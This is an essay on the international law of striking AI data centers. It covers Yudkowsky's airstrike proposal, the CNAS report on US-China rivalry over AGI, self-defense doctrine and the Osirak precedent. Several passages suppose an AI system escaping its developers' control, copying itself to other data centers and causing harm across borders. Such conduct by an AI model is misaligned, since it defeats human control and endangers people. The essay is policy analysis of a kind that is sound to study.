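# The Legality and Credibility of Military Force Against Noncompliant AI Projects

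## What would it mean to enforce AI limits by force, and who has proposed it?

Enforcing limits on artificial intelligence (AI) by force would mean that one or more states use or threaten military force against an AI project that crosses an agreed or declared limit. An AI project here means the people, hardware, software and data that a state or company uses to build an advanced AI system. The usual proposal is an airstrike on a data center (a building or campus of networked computers) after diplomacy and sanctions have failed. Writers who fear that AI could cause human extinction brought the idea to a wide public in 2023. By 2026, analysts of the rivalry between the United States and China were also discussing it, for different reasons. No state is known to have bombed a data center to halt AI development, although Iran struck commercial data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 as part of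 its conflict with the United States.

### Why data centers

Developers make an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a huge body of data. Many thousands of specialized chips share the work and exchange results continuously, so developers pack them close together and supply them with large amounts of electricity and cooling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that on the current path to breakthrough AI, anyone who wants to train and run advanced models has to amass chips in massive data centers.

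These data centers do not move, and a campus with its own substation is hard to hide from a satellite. They are also very expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on such clusters by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP, and the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. A bomb can reach the building and the chips, but the other ingredients of an AI project make poor targets, because researchers carry their knowledge with them and anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them.

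However, it is easier to see a data center than to know what its computers are doing. The same machines can serve online shops, hospitals or a forbidden training run. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, contrasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures. AGI, meaning roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, needs compute, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. A state enforcing a limit would therefore probably find the buildings quickly but struggle to show which of them was breaking the rule.

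### What there is to enforce

As of early October 2026, no treaty in force appears to cap AI development, whether by the size of a training run, the amount of compute in one place or the abilities of the finished system. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the largest models sold in Europe to test and document them, but it does not forbid anyone to build them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on compute. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are at an earlier stage. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) records that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have drafted a treaty that would impose a cap.

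"Enforcement" can refer to either of two hypothetical situations. In the first, many states have signed a treaty and someone breaks it or does not join. In the second, a single state or an alliance announces a limit that nobody else has accepted. A builder that exceeds the limit in the second case has broken no promise and, unless some other rule applies, no law.

### The law on force in outline

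Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids member states to use force, or threaten to use it, against another state's territory or independence. On the prevailing reading, this prohibition applies whatever the attacker's purpose, so even a strike meant to save humanity would need an exception to be lawful.

International lawyers generally accept two exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, Security Council authorization and self-defense. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", which requires a grave use of force, not merely a hostile or dangerous act. Force used in self-defense must also be necessary and proportionate. States and scholars disagree about whether a state may use force against an imminent attack. Considerably fewer would allow a preventive strike against a danger that may arise later. Bombing a data center under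 construction would therefore be difficult to justify as self-defense, since no armed attack has occurred.

The other exception is force authorized by the UN Security Council. The Council may authorize states to use force once it has found a threat to the peace. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat, so a sufficiently alarming AI project could in principle qualify. But authorization takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China and the United States have the AI projects that matter most, and each could veto authorization of a strike on itself.

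If a government invites foreign forces to act on its territory, as Iraq did in 2014 against the Islamic State, their operations are not force against that government, provided they stay within the terms of the invitation. The government may withdraw its invitation. It is contested whether states could consent in advance, by treaty, to being bombed if they later violate it. Under the ordinary law of treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that never joined it.

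The Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. Most proposals for enforcing AI limits rely on the threat to secure compliance, and an actual bombing would mean the policy had failed. A coalition that announced a red line around large training runs would therefore need a legal basis for the announcement itself.

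The laws of war are a separate set of rules on how armed forces must behave once an armed conflict exists. Attackers may aim only at military objectives, must take precautions, and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. These rules bind both sides, whoever started the fighting. A state with a good claim to self-defense could therefore still commit a crime by the way it bombs a particular building, and hitting a proper military target would not make it legal to have started the war.

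### The article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the idea famous in TIME on March 29, 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, and he guessed that making such systems safe could take thirty years or more.

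Because of that expectation, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), cap the compute anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms become more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and make international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk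 of large training runs.

Within days, the debate had shifted from the moratorium to the bombing, and a reporter had raised the article at a White House press briefing. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that would not stop their research. Yudkowsky replied on March 31 that the coalition would use conventional weapons, that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country it struck, and that he still supported the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons. The original article's wording supports him, because it refers to running a risk of nuclear exchange, which fits a conventional strike on a country that has nuclear weapons. But he confirmed the most alarming part of the proposal, which is that the coalition should strike even if the country building the AI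 were a nuclear power and even if it had threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

VICE had an objection that survives the misreading. An airstrike by the United States on China, or the reverse, "would start a war, full stop", and such a war could kill billions. VICE weighed a danger that is real and well studied against one it regarded as speculative, and called the AI systems of the day "stochastic parrots" with no mind to speak of. (The description of the systems has aged worse than the point about war.)

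Some readers who took the risk of extinction seriously also thought the proposal reckless. One remarked that it made sense for somebody who put the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent, and was insane for somebody who put it below 20. Those different estimates explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The case for a policy of strikes also depends on how much it would lower the chance of extinction, compared with how much it would raise the chance of nuclear war. If, for illustration, a threat of bombing would avert one AI catastrophe in ten, it would remove about ten percentage points of risk for someone who starts at 99 percent and two points for someone who starts at 20. If nobody would give in to the threat, it would remove no risk for either of them.

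Critics challenged that second quantity. One asked readers to imagine that China ordered the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or have its data centers bombed. The critic argued that Washington would almost certainly refuse, since complying would invite another ultimatum, and might well speed up its AI research and hide its computers. The same critic added that a world alarmed enough to consider these strikes would have many other options, including enormous spending on safety research, sanctions, and cutting off chip supplies. If those worked, the remaining danger would be smaller, and the case for risking a war over it would be weaker.

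The charge of incitement was a different matter. A number of people quoted the article as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied on March 30 that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. An international treaty, if it is to be effective, may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He thought an honest writer should state such costs openly, and he drew a line between lawful force, which he was asking governments to adopt as policy, and unlawful force by private persons, which he rejected. As an answer to the charge of incitement this seems sufficient. Somebody who asks states to make a treaty and back it with their air forces has not asked anybody to attack a laboratory. (One reader did object that a person shot by a police officer is no less dead for it, and that "violence" is the right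 word in both cases. That is a dispute over vocabulary, and Yudkowsky had not denied the deaths.)

His appeal to lawful force has another weakness. The airstrike sentence concerns "a country outside the agreement", but defenders of the article tended to misread it as describing how a treaty is enforced. One critic imagined Uganda training an AI to find a cure for a disease that plagued its people, and foreign governments ordering it to stop, under threat of bombing, because of a treaty it had never signed. Uganda would not be breaking any promise, and because a treaty places no duties on outsiders, the signatories could not use theirs to justify the strike legally. They would need to rely on self-defense or the Security Council, as any other state would. A police officer's use of force within a country is different because it enforces a law that already applies to the person he threatens.

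Some defenders compared this to a state that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly built such weapons. Few people would be shocked, they said, if other states eventually used force against it. The analogy suggests that governments might tolerate the use of force, but it doesn't settle whether the law permits it. Another participant pointed out that states mostly enforce treaties by other means, such as imposing economic sanctions or no longer meeting their own obligations under the treaty.

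Yudkowsky conceded more than his defenders did, accepting that most international agreements bind only those who sign them and calling an alliance that declares its intent to strike an outsider "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A reader who approved of the raid replied that it had been unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it, so it could hardly support a treaty of the proposed kind. Yudkowsky wanted to enforce the moratorium against non-signatories because he thought it would fail if it needed every country to volunteer, since a single refusal would be enough to end it. He did not expect governments to adopt the policy.

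Yudkowsky's clarification also addressed threats. He supposed that Britain, the United States and China believed a large GPU cluster in Russia might kill everyone, and argued that they would bomb it even if they were certain Russia would retaliate. The worst outcome would then be for Russia to think they were bluffing, so they should announce their intention well in advance. He blamed both world wars on a similar lack of clarity. He noted that the reasoning holds even if the allies are wrong about the cluster, because what matters to Russia is how they will act. But the clearer and more specific the warning, the more plainly it is a threat of force, which the UN Charter prohibits unless there is a lawful ground for the strike itself.

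### From extinction to rivalry

The idea reached mainstream security policy in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program and a former national security staffer in the Obama White House. Stokes assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He doubts that the first state to build it would automatically dominate the other, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

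Stokes makes nine recommendations in the executive summary, none of which is bombing. The relevant one is that Washington hold a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Others call for diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The body of the report covers the means of intervention in more detail. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quoted his passages on sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs are "the final option", which he called the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quoted, via another outlet,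 his observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to the way an earlier generation of officials had to learn how nuclear weapons work before they could make policy about them. Nobody has yet decided to use force, but his proposal moves the recommendation closer to planning, because an agency that collects evidence to justify a strike has already accepted that some evidence would justify one.

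The headlines varied in how much of this they kept. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is compressed but fair. TechRadar's headline presented a last resort as an instruction. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, presented the discussion as a proposal and then reported that people had criticized "the recommendation" as reckless. The OECD does not present the entry as its official view. In its own announcement, CNAS (2026) had mentioned only the choices and risks that both sides would face.

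*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in China's state-run Global Times, responded by calling talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order will collapse if governments may label any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat. It stressed that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, co-founded CNAS in 2007, and suggested that such ideas might enter official policy as people move between think tanks and government. The editorial also treated Stokes's comparison with nuclear policymaking as an admission that he had sought influence from the start, which is a stretch, since most think tanks openly seek influence. American critics agreed with the editorial that such strikes would be dangerous. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight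 in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers and called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers for what they might do in future.

### Enforcing a treaty, beating a rival, stopping an accident

Yudkowsky and Stokes both discuss bombing data centers, but they want different things. Yudkowsky would have the United States give up large training runs along with everyone else, and wrote that China must be able to see that Washington is not seeking an advantage. Stokes is concerned with which state gets AGI. A government does not object to AGI itself if it prepares to steal the technology from China in case China develops it first.

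In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from MIRI, the "Off Switch and Halt" scenario rests on international agreement and on the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. In a separate scenario, "Threat of Sabotage", countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow development. The paper rates the risk of catastrophe as unacceptable in every scenario except "Off Switch and Halt", so people close to Yudkowsky regard mutual sabotage as part of the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the best-known proposal for mutual sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to this forecast, they will therefore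 launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centers, or even bomb the computing and energy infrastructure that training depends on.

TechRadar asked whether China may bomb American data centers if the United States may bomb Chinese ones for fear of AGI. The answer depends on the purpose of the strikes. Someone who wants to enforce a treaty has to say yes, at least in principle, since the limit applies to whoever breaks it, while someone who wants the United States to win the AI race will say no. The purpose also affects what a threatened government can do to avoid a strike. Under a treaty, it can open its data centers to inspectors and keep to the cap. If the attacker's real demand is that it stay behind, no inspection will be enough, and the threatened government has every reason to speed up its AI development.

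A third, narrower aim is to stop an accident. If a particular system seems about to escape its developers' control, it hardly matters who built it or whether they signed anything. The developers might be allies, or a private company whose own government is as alarmed as the neighbors are. If that government consented to outside help or cut the power itself, no question of force between states would arise. If it refused, the attackers could at least argue that the danger was imminent, which a state worried about losing a race in five years' time cannot. They would still have to explain how an out-of-control system amounts to an armed attack by anyone.

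In practice the aims overlap. Yudkowsky wants a treaty because he expects an accident, and Stokes counts large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could change the balance of power. A government that feared defeat would also have good reason to cite extinction risk or broken commitments, since these make a better case before the Security Council than a wish to develop AGI first.

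## Does the right of self-defense cover an AI project that has not yet done harm?

A government that wanted to bomb a foreign data center without the Security Council's authorization would have to claim self-defense. If the AI project had not yet hurt anyone, the claim would fail on nearly every reading of the law that governments have defended. The claim would be strongest if a training run were close to completion, but the government would still have to show that somebody was about to attack, which is difficult when it fears an accident.

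### What a state has to show

A state that invokes self-defense must identify an armed attack, show that force was necessary and proportionate, and report its actions to the Security Council. Wilmshurst (2005) explains these requirements in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, written after consulting a dozen British lawyers and scholars at Chatham House, a London policy institute. Her text is not law, and not everyone she consulted agreed with all of it. But it is relatively permissive about early action, so a claim that fails under it will probably fail under other interpretations of the law too.

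An armed attack involves armed force. Economic damage does not count, however severe, and Wilmshurst applied this even to a computer virus that disables a country's water controls. The attacker must have both the intention and the capability to attack. (Wilmshurst rejects the International Court of Justice's suggestion that the force must also be grave, but a half-built data center uses no force of any kind.)

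Force is necessary only if no practical alternative is likely to stop the attack. A government that bombed a data center would have to show that the alternatives, such as sanctions or a cutoff of chip supplies, had failed, or that it had no time to try them.

Proportionality means using no more force than it takes to end or avert the attack, and not causing damage that is excessive compared with the harm the attack would do. If the expected harm is human extinction, almost any conventional strike is proportionate. The rule would do little to restrain a government that sincerely believed that forecast, and Wilmshurst gives no formula for discounting an enormous but doubtful harm. The restraint has to come from her demand that the evidence be sound and assessed in good faith.

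A state that uses force in self-defense must report it to the Security Council immediately, and its right to use force lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, puts the burden of justification on the state that used force. Wilmshurst says that the state should make its evidence public as far as is reasonable. That would be awkward after an attack on an AI project, because evidence of what a data center's computers were running would probably come from spies.

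### How close must the attack be?

The usual starting point is the British attack on the American steamer Caroline in December 1837. The ship had been carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada, who held Navy Island in the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American side, set the ship on fire and sent it over the Falls, killing an American citizen in the attack. The dispute revived in November 1840, when New York arrested a Canadian who had boasted of taking part, as the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841* recounts. In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, told Britain that it had to show a necessity of self-defense "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this test in 1842 and maintained that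 it had met it.

It is doubtful that the raid met Webster's requirements. People at the time divided largely along national lines, according to *The Merits of the Case*, which also cites a historian who thought the raid hardly qualified. Lawyers still use Webster's formula to judge self-defense before an attack, but they disagree about what it permits.

On the strictest reading, Article 51 forbids a state to use force until an attack has begun. The International Court of Justice has not decided whether this reading is correct. There is no official register of governments' positions, and the closest thing to a count is a 2005 declaration by the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had more than a hundred member states, that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be rewritten or reinterpreted. Some of those governments might still allow a state to forestall missiles that were about to be launched.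 Wilmshurst points out that many lawyers who take the strict view think an attack has begun once preparations are well advanced and the attacker has the intent and the means.

Many other lawyers, along with most Western governments, accept force against an attack that is about to happen. *A more secure world* (2004), the report of a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, described this as long-established law, provided that no other means would stop the attack and the response was proportionate. Annan agreed. But in 2005 the General Assembly said only that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats, and did not interpret Article 51. The panel's reading is influential, but the UN's members have never formally endorsed it.

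Some governments now argue that an attack can be imminent without being close in time, if waiting would lose the last chance to stop it. D'Alessandra calls this contextual rather than temporal imminence. Wilmshurst wrote in 2005 that a state may act when any further delay would leave it unable to defend itself. She thought the gravity of the attack, the attacker's capability and the likelihood of any warning were relevant.

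In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, turned the idea into a list of factors, including how likely the attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether the state would have a later chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. His sixteen principles concerned attacks by private groups, mainly terrorists. *Self-Defense Against Nonstate Actors* (Wilmshurst and Wood, 2017) notes that he published them on his own responsibility.

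Jeremy Wright, the UK Attorney General, adopted Bethlehem's factors as British policy in a speech in January 2017. The United States had used much the same list in 2016, and Australia followed a few months after Wright's speech. At least three governments have therefore taken this view publicly, and others may hold it without announcing it. The United States and Israel seem to have relied on a last-chance argument when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, although D'Alessandra reports that experts disagreed about whether the facts supported it.

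The Bush administration had gone further in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which claimed a right to act against threats that were still forming. *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) describes the reasoning. Dictators could secretly pass weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, so a government that waited for the danger to become clear might act too late, with catastrophic results. On this account, the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting despite uncertainty. The case for striking an AI project early follows the same reasoning.

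Few other governments accepted the American claim. The UN panel replied that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take it to the Security Council. The panel thought that in a world full of perceived threats, letting states act alone would put the global order at too much risk, as *U.N. Panel Rejects Bush Stance on Military Action* reported. According to the NZ Herald, the panel applied this even to weapons programs backed by hostile intent. *The Illegality of the U.S. Policy of Preemptive Self-Defense Under International Law* (2013) argues that the policy exceeds the right of self-defense even when that right is read broadly. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions in its letter to the Council.

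Wilmshurst objects that if a state destroys a threat before it materializes, nobody can establish afterwards whether the strike was justified. The objection is especially strong for AI, because after a bombing the builder would say the model was harmless, the attacker would say it would have killed everyone, and there would be no model to examine.

### Three cases

The table shows whether a state could strike under each reading of the law, assuming for now that the harm an AI system might do would count as an armed attack and that peaceful means had failed.

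| Reading of self-defense | Forbidden cluster under construction | Forbidden training run under way | System already causing harm across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force before an attack begins | No | No | Yes |
| Force against an attack about to happen | No | Only if an attack would follow almost at once | Yes |
| Force at the last chance to stop an attack | Very doubtful | Arguable | Yes |
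| Force against threats still forming (US, 2002) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim of self-defense is weakest against a cluster that is still under construction, which is the case Yudkowsky wrote about in TIME. Wilmshurst holds that even possessing weapons of mass destruction does not give other states a right of self-defense unless there is hostile intent to use them. An unfinished cluster is much further from an attack than such weapons are.

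Construction is the most convenient moment to strike a data center, but it is not the last chance to act. A supporter could argue that it is, because once the data center is running, the builder may finish a model and copy its weights to places nobody can find. (Israel made a similar case for bombing the Osirak reactor before it held fuel.) But the builder still has to install the chips, start the training run and complete it, and each step leaves time for something other than force to work.

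The argument for self-defense is stronger once a training run is under way, because bombing the data center would achieve little after the run ends. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, defines a category that roughly fits this situation. It calls force "pre-emptive" when a state acts against a particular, tangible course of action that it expects to turn into an armed attack shortly. Such force comes earlier than stopping an enemy who is about to launch missiles, but later than acting against a danger that is merely possible.

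The link between the finished model and an attack is missing. It would exist if the builder planned to use the model to disable a rival's nuclear forces and the rival had evidence of the plan. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, similarly argued that an Iranian nuclear weapon that did not yet exist was an imminent threat because Israel could reasonably assume that Iran would fire it as soon as it was produced.

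If the builder only planned to sell the model to customers, the attacker would have to argue that the model would do the harm by itself, almost as soon as it was completed. Some researchers expect this of a superintelligence, but many do not, and a government would struggle to persuade the Security Council while the experts disagreed. The best reply, from a treatise quoted in *JUSTICE*, is that no state can be expected to wait for a first attack that might destroy its capacity to resist. This is a strong argument if superintelligence would leave no opportunity to recover. But the treatise was defending action against imminent dangers, so the attacker would still have to show that the danger is imminent.

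Once a system is causing harm across borders, a state acting in self-defense no longer has to show that an attack is imminent, but it still has to show that force is necessary. The host government may be able to cut the power itself, or may ask for help. If the system has already copied itself to other data centers, bombing one of them will not end the harm, so the strike would not meet the necessity requirement. The law is therefore most permissive after harm has begun, when a strike is also most likely to be too late.

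### Can an accident be an armed attack?

The table generously assumes that the harm would count as an attack. In the accident that Yudkowsky fears, a system kills people at home and abroad, but nobody attacks anybody. Wilmshurst's requirement that the attacker intend to attack would exclude this case unless we regard the system itself as the attacker. But a computer program is not a state, and it is not obviously a "non-state actor" in the sense lawyers mean.

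Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, makes the most relevant argument on the other side, although it concerns a different question. He asks whether a state breaches Article 2(4) when an AI system it deployed does violence the state never intended. Most commentators who have considered intention think the state must have meant to use force against the country that was hit. Buchan thinks intention is irrelevant, provided the state caused the harm.

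Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct and that it is not too remote from that conduct. Under the standard that Australia and New Zealand have endorsed for cyber operations, harm is not too remote if, roughly, a reasonable state would have expected it. In one of Buchan's examples, which comes close to a loss of control, a state builds an AI system to defend its own networks, and the system malfunctions and attacks computers in another country. Buchan sees no good reason why the state should escape responsibility.

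Buchan's evidence includes the American air strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The aircraft was using an outdated map. China told the Security Council that the strike was a blatant transgression of international law, "[w]hether deliberate or not". Buchan concedes that China did not specifically cite the ban on force. He also relies on recent government statements about cyber operations, none of which makes intention a condition of a breach.

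Even if Buchan is right that a state can break the ban on force by accident, the victim does not necessarily gain a right to respond with force, because the International Court of Justice treats an armed attack as a narrower category than a use of force. China did not claim a right to use force against the United States after the bombing of its embassy. That incident was over, however, whereas a runaway AI system might continue to do damage. Supporters of military action could argue that self-defense exists to avert harm rather than to punish fault, so the victims of a continuing catastrophe should not have to prove that anyone intended it. This seems to be their best argument, but no international court appears to have ruled on it.

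The kind of harm matters too. Death and physical destruction clearly qualify as effects of force, so a system that made airliners crash would meet the test. Buchan reports that a growing number of states would also count cyber operations that cripple computer networks, if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Only a few would count purely economic harm, such as a stock market crash.

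Buchan's approach cannot justify a strike before any harm has occurred. He reads Article 2(4) as a rule about effects, so a state that sends troops into another country has not used force until they damage something or hurt someone. Training a model within a state's own borders is even further from a use of force.

If most governments had signed a treaty declaring large training runs dangerous, a state that went ahead with one anyway could hardly say afterwards that nobody had foreseen the harm. Under the foreseeability standard, the treaty would therefore help to establish that state's responsibility for a catastrophe.

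Breaking the treaty would still not be an armed attack, because exceeding a compute cap, like exceeding a fishing quota, involves no violence. A secret breach might be evidence of hostile intent, and it would strengthen an attacker's claim of self-defense if the attacker had other evidence of a planned attack. Without that other evidence, the breach shows only that the builder wanted a larger model than the treaty allowed.

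### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A state that could not show self-defense might admit that its strike broke the rules but plead an excuse. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, listed the accepted excuses in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and two of them seem at first to fit such a strike.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer comply with its obligations. A party to an AI treaty might, for example, freeze a violator's assets or stop chip exports that a trade agreement required it to allow. But Article 50 of the Commission's articles bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. Countermeasures are also allowed only against a state that has broken an obligation, so they could not be used against a country for ignoring the cap if it never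 signed the treaty.

The plea of necessity seems to fit the risk of extinction closely. Under Article 25, a state may breach an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The Commission gives the example of the tanker Torrey Canyon, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil still on board, saying that everything else had failed, and no state protested.

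However, Britain bombed an abandoned ship at sea, not another country's territory. Under Article 26, no excuse can justify breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. D'Alessandra, like most international lawyers, counts the ban on aggression among these norms. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the bombardment of another state's territory as an example. This makes it difficult to defend an airstrike by arguing that only aggression has peremptory status and that a single small raid is a lesser use of force.

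A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. A government that had spent years racing to build advanced AI would find it hard to argue that it had no part in the danger posed by a rival's data center.

### Would the threat itself be lawful?

Under the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, a government may threaten only force that it could lawfully use. The legality of a declared policy of striking data centers therefore depends on whether the strikes would be lawful, even though the policy's advocates hope never to carry them out.

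The legality of a threat therefore depends heavily on how the policy is worded. A threat to bomb any cluster above a certain size would fall under the weakest of the three cases, and would be unlawful on every reading except the American claim of 2002. A government would have a much better defense if it promised to act against a system that was already killing its citizens, and only if the host government could not or would not shut it down, though the doubts about accidents would still apply. A promise to ask the Security Council for authorization, and to strike only if it agreed, would be lawful.

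Planning in private is not a threat because, as Buchan notes, a threat requires a state to manifest an intention to use force against its target. A scenario exercise of the kind CNAS recommends would not do this, although leaking the results to Beijing might. Similarly, the Court did not hold that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. It said that the legality of a deterrence policy depends on the particular use of force the policy envisages.

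In the same opinion, by the casting vote of its president, the Court declined to decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's very survival was at stake. That passage concerns the weapons a state may use once it is acting in self-defense. Supporters of strikes might cite it to argue that a threat to survival could also excuse bombing a data center with conventional weapons, but the judges did not say that such a threat creates a right of self-defense where there is no armed attack.

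Governments often threaten force and rarely face legal penalties for doing so. An unlawful threat could still undermine the treaty it was meant to protect. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was brought about by a threat of force that violates the UN Charter. A country that joined an AI moratorium because others had threatened to bomb its data centers could later argue that the moratorium had never bound it.

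## What did the strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria establish?

Israel bombed unfinished nuclear reactors at Osirak in Iraq in 1981 and at Al Kibar in Syria in 2007. These raids are among the closest precedents for bombing a data center under construction, because neither reactor had harmed anybody and Israel acted on a forecast of what each would produce. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid on Iraq. Hardly any government objected to the raid on Syria, and lawyers disagree about whether that silence changed the law.

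### A reactor under inspection

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq the research reactor later known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France instead supplied a reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water and made plutonium slowly. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA expected the reactor to make about 1 kilogram a year, while Iraq's own scientists expected 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8.

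Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. But Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports. To get enough plutonium for one weapon, Reiter writes, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool some 1,200 times without anyone noticing. They would also have used more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

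Some people trusted the inspections less. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that they would probably fail, and Iraq had in fact kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, saying that an Iranian air raid had left the building unsafe. (Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel.)

Israel tried sabotage first. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulon and damaged the reactor cores, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, killing a French technician and others.

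Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense. It argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and that years of appeals to Iraq's European suppliers had achieved nothing. Iraq's reactor was due to start up within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Israel was in effect arguing that the strike was lawful because it was the last chance to act, a view of the law that Britain and Australia officially adopted decades later.

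### Resolution 487

On June 19, twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members voted for it, including the United States and Britain. The resolution condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations" and called on Israel to refrain from any such acts "or threats thereof". It also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and that the attack seriously threatened the whole IAEA safeguards system. However, the Council imposed no sanctions, and the United States penalized Israel by holding back some aircraft deliveries for the summer.

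The resolution is strong evidence against a right of preventive strike, although the Security Council is not a court and its members vote for political as well as legal reasons. Countries on both sides of the Cold War voted for it, as did developing countries. Some of the governments that voted for it accept force against an imminent attack, so the strictest reading of Article 51 does not explain the result. Britain's representative applied the test from the Caroline dispute and said that Israel had faced no instant or overwhelming necessity.

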